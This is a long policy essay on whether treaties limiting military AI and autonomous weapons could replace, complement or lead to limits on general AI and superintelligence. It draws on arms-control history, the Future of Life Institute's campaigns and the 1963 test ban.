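# Arms Control for Military AI and Limits on Artificial General Intelligence: Can One Replace the Other?

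## What weapons rules and limits on general AI each try to control

Arms control is agreed restraint between states on developing, holding or using a weapon or military capability. Treaties have covered poison gas, landmines, nuclear missiles and lasers built to blind people. Since the mid-2010s, campaigners and some governments have wanted to add artificial intelligence (AI) to the list, mostly for particular military uses, such as weapons that pick their own targets or software that helps launch nuclear missiles. More recently, other people, and sometimes the same ones, have asked for limits on the most capable general-purpose AI, whoever builds it and for whatever purpose.

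Weapons rules and limits on general AI are easy to confuse because both can be called "arms control for AI". Narrow rules restrict a particular military use of AI, whatever system performs it, while general rules restrict building or releasing highly capable general-purpose AI for any use. Whether narrow rules could replace general ones depends on what each would cover, and working that out requires some definitions.

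### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

A narrow AI system does one job, sometimes far better than any person. AlphaGo outdoes humans at the board game Go, and AlphaFold outdoes them at predicting the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reviews, grades skill and breadth separately. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them.

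Those are working definitions, and rival definitions differ widely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, a team mostly from Google DeepMind, sets AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the level of a well-educated adult, measured across ten cognitive domains. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. A machine that only matched human experts in every field would fall between their two definitions, and a treaty banning superintelligence in their sense would permit it. They treat intelligence as a continuum and see no need for an exact threshold, which is reasonable in a research paper, but a treaty has to set one.

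The military terms do not depend on how capable the software is. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, though diplomats have argued for years over the legal wording. A decision-support system proposes targets or courses of action for a human to approve. A cheap drone with a simple image classifier can be an autonomous weapon, but no limit on general AI would cover it, and weapons rules likewise leave some general AI uncovered.

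### Where a rule can bite

A rule can apply to the use of an AI system, the weapon that contains it, the capability of the underlying model, or the inputs needed to make that model. The main inputs are specialised chips and training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and regulators often treat it as a proxy for capability.

The general-purpose models of the Chinese company DeepSeek could come under all four. In October 2025 Reuters reported on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records from China's military and its suppliers. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they said would take human planners 48 hours. A rule on use could restrict that kind of planning. In a patent filing, Beihang University described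 using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms that target small, slow aircraft. A rule on weapons could cover the swarm but not the planning tool. A capability rule would rely on tests of the model itself, so it would bind civilian users as well as the army.

As for inputs, the United States banned exports of Nvidia's A100 chip to China in September 2022. Reuters still found 35 patent applications over two years in which academics at military-linked universities cited the A100, compared with 15 that cited Huawei's domestic alternative. These filings concern military AI research in general, not DeepSeek's own training. The chips may have reached China before the ban, and a patent filing doesn't prove that anyone built what it describes.

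Rules on use and rules on weapons both let an army keep a model that a software change could turn to the forbidden task. Rules on inputs avoid that problem but have others. The defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that training a large model takes far more compute than running it. Controlling chips therefore works well before a model is trained, but poorly once someone has released, leaked or stolen it. A fixed compute limit also becomes less restrictive over time as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year, with some estimates near sixfold. At those rates, a developer could match today's performance in two years with a ninth, or even a thirty-sixth, of the compute.

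### Substitute, complement or stepping stone

People who favour weapons rules may be making any of three claims about those rules, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Weapons rules can substitute for limits on general AI only if they make those limits unnecessary. That would be plausible if every serious danger from general AI had to involve a military use that a rule could name, such as a launch order or a drone strike. A single serious danger that involves no such use counts heavily against the claim. Loss of control is the obvious candidate, because Bengio and colleagues class it among the malfunctions of general-purpose AI, and a malfunction can occur without any military use.

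Weapons rules and limits on general AI are *complements* if they address different dangers and don't interfere with each other. The first condition is fairly easy to show, but the second is harder because both efforts depend on the same diplomats and donors, and on the limited willingness of the United States and China to sign anything. It would be evidence against the claim if a campaign group had to drop one aim to pursue the other, or if governments accepted a weapons rule in exchange for leaving frontier models alone. It would be evidence for the claim if a group pursued both aims without setting back either.

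Calling weapons rules a *stepping stone* implies that they help bring about limits on general AI, and history gives this idea some support. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier and longer study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Scharre and Lamberth judge that the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines probably made possible the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They also trace the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons to ancient taboos on poison. But in each example, the later rule covered a weapon much like the one covered by the earlier rule. Landmines and cluster munitions have much more in common than a type of drone has with the main product of a civilian industry.

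One treaty coming before another is weak evidence that the first led to the second, because improved relations between rivals can produce both. Better evidence would be negotiators reusing the earlier treaty's inspectors or definitions, or explaining that it had changed what they thought possible. The claim would be weaker if decades passed with no further treaty, or if governments cited a weapons rule as their reason for doing no more.

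### Why arms control succeeds or fails

States compete in arms far more often than they agree to stop. According to the CNAS study, the success of arms control depends on whether states want restraint and whether it is feasible. In deciding whether they want it, states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and military value usually matters more. Nearly all states have given up chemical weapons but not nuclear ones, which cause more suffering, because nuclear weapons give an advantage that nothing else does. Armies gave up little when blinding lasers were banned, since they could still dazzle an enemy temporarily.

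Feasibility depends on four things: a clear line, armed forces that can keep to it, a way to check the other side, and a manageable number of states that have to agree. Some early rules failed on the first two. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas in projectiles, and Germany then released chlorine from canisters. States also required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which exposed the submarine to attack by any merchant crew with a gun.

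AI does badly on several of these counts. It is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a submarine, and the two analysts compare a pledge of "no AI" to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". They conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but they do not dismiss arms control for AI altogether. Industrial-age states agreed to limits on exploding bullets and poison gas without restricting civilian chemistry, and some of those limits held. Bans on specific military uses of AI might work similarly, particularly if they are simple and based on what a weapon is for, because the technical details will change.

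Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It is difficult for military AI because a smart bomb can look just like a dumb one, and a state could update a weapon's software after inspectors left. The CNAS study also considers limits on features that outsiders can see, such as a ban on all small armed drones, however simple their software, and rules for observable behaviour, such as how uncrewed ships act near other vessels. Neither helps with AI inside nuclear command, which an adversary cannot observe. The remaining option is to restrict chips and large-scale computing, which does not single out military uses. Negotiators who want a verifiable limit on a weapon may therefore end up limiting general AI.

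An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons also learns how one might attack the base. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this problem to explain why states seldom agree to arms control. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but they argue that a state can always prove its good faith by opening its territory.

Their model has a state B that may arm in secret and a state A that wants assurance it will not. Without inspections, a deal is possible only if

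$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda\,[W-V]$$

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. A round of secret investment costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. Success is worth $W$ to B, compared with the $V$ it would get under punishment. The left-hand side is what B stands to lose. The deal creates a surplus $S$ by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. B loses its share if the investment succeeds, because A then sees the new weapon, or if it fails but A's spies detect the attempt, which they do with probability $\tau$. The factor $\delta$ discounts the future. When spies cannot see much, as with software, $\tau$ is low and the condition is harder to meet.

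Inspections make cheating by B easier to detect, but they also improve A's prospects in a conflict with B. Beyond some level of inspection, A does better by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. If deterring B takes more inspection than that, no level of inspection can make the deal work.

The historical cases fit reasonably well. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use what the inspectors saw to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain refused the inspections that France insisted on, and the most successful agreement limited large warships, which spies could count from outside.

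### Which technologies states can check

Almost all technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, so the label alone predicts very little. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two measures instead. Distinguishability is how easily the military form of a technology can be told from the civilian form. Integration is how deeply a technology is built into a state's armed forces and economy. States need closer inspection when the two forms look alike, but close inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies by these measures, and some moved between categories over time.

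| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 | Inspection exposes secrets, but states can often do without it: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish | States need intrusive inspection and can usually bear it: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": biotechnology since the 1950s, drones, cyber weapons |

Missiles show how much it can matter whether military and civilian versions of a technology are easy to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads. The United States stopped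 asking for inspections, and the first limits on long-range missiles followed. Better satellites and a shared fear of nuclear war no doubt helped, but Vaynman and Volpe give much of the credit to the clearer difference between missiles and space rockets.

In biotechnology, by contrast, dangerous agents are microscopic, the same equipment serves peaceful and military work, and the industry spread through the whole economy after the molecular biology revolution. States did ban biological weapons in 1972, but that agreement, the only one in the dead zone, has had serious verification problems ever since.

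Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too. They suggest regulating what states do with such technology instead of what they possess, and accept that violations would then come to light only after the damage is done. They excluded components such as microprocessors from their data because these cannot be weapons on their own, so their result is weaker evidence about rules on chips. They do expect that most of what they excluded would score badly on both measures. By contrast, some advocates of a treaty against superintelligence believe it would be easier to verify than a weapons rule.

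### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to any proposed rule, whether its target is narrow or general. Can the target be defined? Can compliance be checked? Do the powerful states want the rule? Which risks does it cover?

A definition has to be clear enough for an officer or a data-centre manager to tell whether they are breaking the rule. Verification must catch cheating without revealing more information than states will tolerate. The evidence on both points will often be technical.

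The motives of powerful states are less clear. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that governments have pursued disarmament, stability and their own advantage, often all at once, so a treaty can succeed even when their motives are selfish. Sceptics at the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, doubt that hostile rivals will ever limit capabilities they think critical to their goals. They add that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep the arms control process going. If they are right, good verification is not enough, because someone also has to act on the violations it detects. The objection should apply most strongly to general AI if governments come to see it as decisive.

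Supporters of a feasible rule are most tempted to skip the question of which risks it addresses. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market. A weapons rule might address some malicious use but hardly any systemic effects. It may also be less effective than promised against the risks of military AI. In a 2019 comparison with nuclear arms control, Maas argued that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", which complex systems produce in ordinary operation, and that assurances of "meaningful human control" are therefore largely inadequate.

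## The Future of Life Institute: from a weapons ban to a halt on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit, active since 2014, that tries to keep powerful technologies from causing large-scale harm. It has campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2015 and for limits on general AI since 2023, and it continues both campaigns. Its history is useful evidence on whether weapons rules make limits on general AI easier to achieve, and whether one organisation can push for both without weakening either effort.

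### The weapons campaign, 2015 to 2018

On 28 July 2015, at a large AI conference, researchers released the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) hosted. They called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", but excluded cruise missiles and drones whose targets a human picks. The signers argued that autonomous weapons need no rare or costly materials, so once a major power started building them, they would spread to every serious army and then to terrorists and warlords. They also compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

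Company heads next implored the states in the UN weapons talks to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", in a letter that the Future of Life Institute (2017) announced on 20 August. The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, which the Future of Life Institute (2018) published on 18 July, asked more of its signatories, who promised to take no part in developing, making, trading or using such weapons, whatever governments did.

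In *The Risks Posed By Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written for FLI that September, Conn (2018) counted nearly 4,000 researchers behind the 2015 letter and 137 chief executives behind the 2017 one. The pledge had the support of 240 organisations and nearly 3,100 individuals. Conn also accused a few countries, especially Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia, of obstructing the talks. FLI had persuaded many of the people who build AI, but not the most important governments.

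### Would a weapons treaty be practice for AGI?

By 2020, FLI had the impression that some people worried about catastrophe from AI thought autonomous weapons were unimportant. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found FLI and now runs it, answered them in an essay that year. He argued that governing autonomous weapons would be practice for governing AGI, that the cheapest of these weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, and that they would make war more likely. Only the first argument presents a weapons treaty as a step toward governing AGI, while the other two would justify a treaty even if nobody ever built AGI.

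The ban he sought was fairly narrow. Even if fully achieved, it would not have restricted cyberweapons or software that helps officers find targets or plan. He also worried less about weapons that attack crewed vehicles than about weapons that hunt people.

The argument that limiting autonomous weapons would be practice for limiting AGI rests on similarities between the two. Rivals may race to build either because each fears coming second, and racing makes safety worse. Secrecy is likely in both cases, and so is worry about losing control, at first because the systems are incompetent and later because they are competent. Aguirre added that the institutions then working on AI rules, such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tended to leave out military questions so that members could agree more easily. As a result, nobody was learning how to get armed rivals to agree about AI. He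 saw autonomous weapons as the easiest place to win an agreement between military powers because they had little public support and few companies lobbying for them.

An easy weapons ban may be poor practice for limiting superintelligence, though. Aguirre wanted the first bans to cover weapons with high potential for abuse and little real advantage for major powers. States have given up such weapons before, including blinding lasers, but that record is a poor guide to how they would treat a technology they thought decisive.

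Critics who replied to the essay doubted that AGI would come from the military. One put the chance at 30% or more that the first sufficiently powerful system would come from work on science, engineering or profitable services, which treaties about warfare do not cover. Aguirre largely conceded the point. He said that if AGI developed firmly in the private sector, arms control would be a less relevant precedent and civilian bodies like the OECD would matter more. Since nobody knew where it would develop, he wanted to plan for both. Five years later, FLI was warning that leading AI companies had the stated goal of building superintelligence. By Aguirre's own reasoning, the argument from practice is weaker now than when he made it.

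The same critic thought the line between autonomous and other weapons too hard to draw. A rule that keeps "a human in the loop" changes little if the human sits in an office and presses "confirm" every time. Aguirre replied that a hard problem may still be worth working on, and that he had seen experts brought together on this one come up with plenty of good ideas. He proposed banning a few well-defined classes, starting with small drones that kill people, and leaving the grey area to negotiators, so the ban wouldn't depend on a single line. The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) similarly proposes prohibiting systems that target people or lack meaningful human control, and limiting when and where the rest can be used. It also points out that talks on cluster munitions began before anyone had agreed on a definition.

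Critics also feared that a useless treaty would use up the goodwill that countries and companies had for global rules on AI. One of them added that FLI would lose credibility on AGI if it lobbied for a bad rule on weapons. Aguirre saw no reason to think goodwill was limited and expected each agreement to make the next one easier, but he conceded that it might run out, as political capital does in a legislature. He said that if he had to choose, a workable treaty on powerful AI was clearly more important than one on weapons. He took the 1972 ban on biological weapons as his model. That treaty has had trouble with verification, so it is weaker evidence that states can check compliance with a ban than that they can agree to one.

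### Cheap weapons of mass destruction

Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people with very little organisation behind them. Guns do not meet this definition. As Jones (2021) explained in a later article for FLI, *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, an army that buys twice as many guns also has to recruit twice as many soldiers, whereas one person could launch a swarm of any size.

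Aguirre imagined a tiny $100 drone, built from smartphone parts and armed with something like a bullet. If half the drones succeed, each death takes two drones and costs $200. He doubled that to $400 to cover delivery, so 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. He thought the 200,000 drones might fit into a shipping container. A single nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions in development.

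The multiplication is right, but the price and the success rate are guesses. At $500 per drone and a success rate of one in ten, the same method gives $10,000 per death and $1 billion for 100,000 deaths, and the attacker needs a million drones. One critic argued for a higher price and a lower success rate, saying that $100 drones flew about 100 metres and that consumer models with a range of a few kilometres cost several hundred dollars. The critic added that a swarm leaving one container at 20 kilometres an hour would need half an hour to reach people 10 kilometres away, and most of them would be indoors or warned by then. Aguirre answered that this assumed a limited attacker and a public willing to pay for defences everywhere. He agreed that small states were more likely buyers than lone terrorists, which makes an attack by one person with a container less plausible.

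Drones have since killed many civilians, but not in the way Aguirre described. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited in Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Some of those drones were semi-autonomous. These casualties occurred over six months of a civil war and fell some way short of what he described.

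### The chance of a wider war

Aguirre's argument about war starts from the best case for autonomous weapons, which is that they spare soldiers. Suppose a war between human armies would kill $N$ soldiers and has a probability $p_n$ of growing into a nuclear war that kills $M$ people. Machines spare the soldiers but change the probability to $p_y$. Expected deaths are $N+p_nM$ with human armies and $p_yM$ with machines, so the machines make things worse when

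$$p_y-p_n>\frac{N}{M}$$

If 50,000 soldiers were spared in a conflict and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, a rise of 0.005 percentage points in the risk of nuclear war would cancel the benefit. That is one extra nuclear war in every 20,000 such conflicts.

Aguirre's essay gives the difference in deaths as $(p_y-p_n)(M-N)$, but his own terms give $(p_y-p_n)M-N$. The two formulas hardly differ when the rise in risk is large. With his, however, any rise means that the machines cause more deaths overall, so there is no threshold below which they save lives. If the probability went up by 0.001 percentage points, his formula would give about 10,000 extra deaths, while the correct one would give 40,000 lives saved.

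The argument depends on the disputed premise that autonomous weapons raise the probability of nuclear war at all. Aguirre's main reason is that weapons built to fight other autonomous weapons have to be unpredictable to the enemy and will react to each other too fast for anyone to step in. Jones cites a wargame by the research institute RAND in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Critics reply that a clash in which nobody dies is easier to settle, because a state can pay for a lost machine. A single wargame is weak evidence, and the critics' reply is also conjecture.

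If the premise holds even slightly, Aguirre has the stronger case on expected deaths. He cited estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of nuclear war over the next few decades, with 1 to 7 billion deaths. Raising that risk by a tenth would add between 500,000 and about 150 million expected deaths. A critic pointed out that conflicts involving states then killed about 87,000 people a year, and that automation might save some 650,000 lives over three decades if it reduced the toll by a quarter. But with middling values of 4 billion deaths and a 10% chance of war, raising the nuclear risk by one part in 600 would cancel out that saving. The critic came to agree that escalation mattered much more than some of the direct effects.

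### Other uses for the same effort

Some people who share FLI's worry about AI would put the effort elsewhere. Kyle Bogosian, who had served in an artillery unit and was starting a research proposal for the US Army's research office, argued in 2017 against working on a ban at all. He thought AGI would have such broad uses that restricting one or two of them would make little difference, especially since military power comes from economic power. No army was at the cutting edge of AI research anyway. He also took the literature to show that arms control works only for weapons that are not vital.

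Bogosian also answered the worry about more frequent wars. He argued that if it is wrong to keep soldiers safe because leaders will then fight more readily, body armour and medics are wrong too. He later roughly estimated that if civilians are half of a war's dead, replacing every soldier with a machine would halve the deaths, so wars would have to more than double in frequency before the total rose. He also noted that a remotely piloted vehicle keeps soldiers just as safe as an autonomous one. This is a real problem for a treaty on autonomy, which would leave this cause of war in place.

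Bogosian hoped that armies would build AI to high standards, overseen by ethics panels, and that these standards would spread to civilian systems. That now looks optimistic. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference, found that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what their weapons can do without a human. Bogosian's doubt that military limits would do much about AGI has held up better, and it is a strong objection to treating them as a substitute for limits on AGI.

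Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors, takes the danger more seriously, listing AGI risk, nuclear war and war between great powers among the things military AI could make worse. But it advises donors against concentrating on a legally binding ban. It recommends that they fund research on strategic risks such as nuclear stability, and start with the few states most likely to build the weapons, perhaps through bilateral talks, instead of trying to include every state. It also favours confidence-building measures, meaning modest steps such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises that make rivals less likely to misread each other. These suit powerful states better than a ban does, but they leave the weapons in service.

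Simmons-Edler and colleagues come closest to saying that weapons should have priority over AGI. They complain that autonomous weapons get comparatively little attention, although the danger "requires fewer assumptions about the course of technological development" and is therefore nearer. They grant that the weapons may obey military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Even then, they argue, war would become easier to start because fewer of the attacker's own people would die. They want armies to keep a significant human presence on the battlefield regardless of what the machines can do, which avoids the gap that Bogosian found.

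A danger that depends on fewer assumptions is more certain, but not necessarily larger. A donor who thought a catastrophe from AGI was a tenth as likely as one from weapons could still prioritize AGI if its catastrophe would kill a thousand times as many people. The case for prioritizing weapons is stronger if their dangers are also easier to reduce, but the paper's outlook on this is pessimistic. It states that the time to discuss full bans "seems increasingly in the past".

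The two aims conflict directly on one point in the paper. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to regulate explicit weapons research and military datasets but leave civilian hardware, AI models and basic research alone. They call restrictions on AI hardware and software futile for stopping the spread of autonomous weapons. The Russian Lancet drone, for example, tracks targets with a small commercial Nvidia module. They fear that a public backlash against autonomous weapons will lead to limits on AI research in general. People who want a compute limit on frontier models could therefore be opposed by some supporters of weapons rules.

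### The turn to general AI, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute began targeting general AI on 22 March 2023, with an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

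The statement drew an unusual mix of signers. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton alongside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, adds five Nobel laureates and Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama. An early newsletter from the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported more than 15,000 signatures, and the count on the statement's page later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a partner's petition. The 2015 weapons letter has 34,378, but signature counts depend heavily on publicity, so the difference is only a rough sign of which cause draws more people.

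The statement is less developed as a rule for states than the weapons proposals are. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", a threshold nobody can test for before building the system. It does not specify who would judge the scientific consensus or how anyone would detect violations. The wording is good enough for its stated purpose, which is to make opposition visible. Aguirre has separately proposed limits on computing power, which inspectors could at least measure.

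FLI pressed both causes in September 2026. In the middle of the month it held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, where Senator Bernie Sanders called for a complete ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Aguirre sounded milder in Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*, saying that developers should show they can control a system before they build it and that the goal was to redirect AI, not stop it. On 24 September, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. Four days later FLI's policy director, Brakel (2026), demanded immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, in *We must pressure AI companies*.

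On the day of Brakel's statement, FLI also posted a report about a forum in New York that it had sponsored with six governments, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former statesmen. Ministers and UN officials at the forum urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at the Geneva conference in November. Aguirre had once told Computer Weekly that the Geneva process was "a dead end", because its consensus rule lets a few countries block anything meaningful. The November conference led only to two more years of talks, about rules that might be voluntary.

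FLI therefore campaigned for a halt on superintelligence without the precedent that Aguirre had hoped for. His prediction that a weapons treaty would help remains untested, because there is no treaty. FLI kept the methods of its weapons campaign, with short open letters, famous signers and an appeal to the people who build the technology. At the Washington assembly, Sanders looked to a much older precedent, the nuclear agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev.

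FLI's record is better evidence that the two aims are compatible. It took up limits on general AI without dropping the weapons treaty, and nothing suggests that diplomats held its views on superintelligence against it. Its emphasis has shifted, however. In December 2026 its home page listed four recent projects, none of them about weapons. That list is a crude measure of emphasis, and a breakdown of staff time and spending would be better.

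### Do the two aims compete for attention?

The best experiments on distraction come from a related dispute over whether talk of human extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

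Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was within ten years and how great the impact would be. The table shows how much the ratings of those who read the existential-risk headlines differed from the control group's, with p-values adjusted for the large number of tests.

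| Rating | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Reading about extinction made people more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more worried about the other risks. If extinction stories distracted people from those risks, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which just missed statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third study.

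The experiments covered immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so they did not test whether superintelligence distracts from autonomous weapons. They also did not test legislators, diplomats or donors. That matters because a member of the public can worry more about everything at once, while a foreign ministry with three people working on AI has to choose which meetings they attend. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, likewise treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

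The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the same distinction between individual opinions and the coalitions that influence policy. In comments quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, he says he was wrong to believe in distraction at either level. In his view, the people worried about safety and the people worried about ethics have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although they generally would not cooperate. However, the article argues that ethics campaigns have made "safety" a toxic word in the Trump administration, which hurts those who warn of extinction. A reader of the article pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether attention to present harms reduces concern about extinction. That effect would be more worrying for FLI than the reverse, since a weapons treaty might persuade governments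 that they had dealt with AI.

Experts don't treat either danger as the obvious priority. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, each could pick three top concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. The combined entry for weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities got 21.6%.

The weapons campaign's strongest competition for public support may come from concerns about jobs and children. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children mobilised people most, while those about existential risk mobilised them least in every demographic group. FLI has been moving towards jobs and child safety. Union leaders were on the speakers' list at its Washington assembly, and in March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies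 to protect families from AI companion apps. If the weapons campaign is becoming less of a priority within FLI, child safety may be as much a reason as superintelligence.

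## The 1963 test ban and the 1972 ban on biological weapons: did partial treaties lead further?

Two Cold War treaties help test Aguirre's expectation that each agreement makes the next one easier. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1972 governments banned biological weapons and left chemical weapons for later. Both times the parties agreed on the easier part of a larger ban and promised in writing to keep negotiating about the rest.

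### Three inspections or seven

Between 1953 and 1958 the three nuclear powers held 231 tests in the atmosphere, and people around the world grew afraid of the radioactive fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out whether a ban could be verified. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. They expected it to detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

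Debris from an atmospheric test drifts across borders, so rivals can detect the test from home. An underground test may leave little evidence except a tremor that could pass for a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. It usually proposed 20 visits a year, meant to cover a fifth of the tremors on Soviet territory that it could not identify. In 1959 it told the Soviets that the problem was worse than the Geneva scientists had thought. The Soviets disputed this, and they were right, because the US Air Force had badly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The Air Force's work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

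After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The United States and Britain asked for seven in April 1963, although President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

A simple example gives a sense of what the gap meant. Suppose 100 unexplained tremors occur in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose $q$ sites at random. The chance that they visit at least one test is

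$$1-\binom{95}{q}\Big/\binom{100}{q}$$

which comes to about 14% for three inspections, 31% for seven and 68% for 20. Good intelligence about where to look would raise all three figures. Seven inspections were clearly better than three, but nothing in the arithmetic shows how much risk of exposure is enough to deter a cheat. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, accordingly treats both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept.

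Later events support Daley. According to an internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), better instruments had by July 1965 made three inspections as good as seven in 1963. If the dispute had been mainly technical, that should have nearly settled it. But the Soviets had withdrawn Khrushchev's offer after signing the partial treaty, and the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff still objected. They argued that the Soviets could hold tests too small for any instrument to detect, leaving inspectors with no site to visit.

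Both sides had other reasons to avoid a full ban. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman's model centres on this fear. The Joint Chiefs believed that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. By July 1963 Khrushchev was refusing even a single inspection. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty made inspectors unnecessary, and the negotiators then needed only ten days (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

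### Testing moves underground

The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere. Some of their underground tests still leaked radioactive gas across borders, possibly breaching the treaty, but the US and Soviet governments agreed not to raise the leaks in public, according to the National Security Archive (2013). France and China never signed and went on to hold 69 atmospheric tests between them.

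The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. According to Fedchenko's yearly counts in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 1,199 of them from 1964 onwards, two-thirds of all their nuclear tests. Worldwide, there were 1,387 underground tests in that period.

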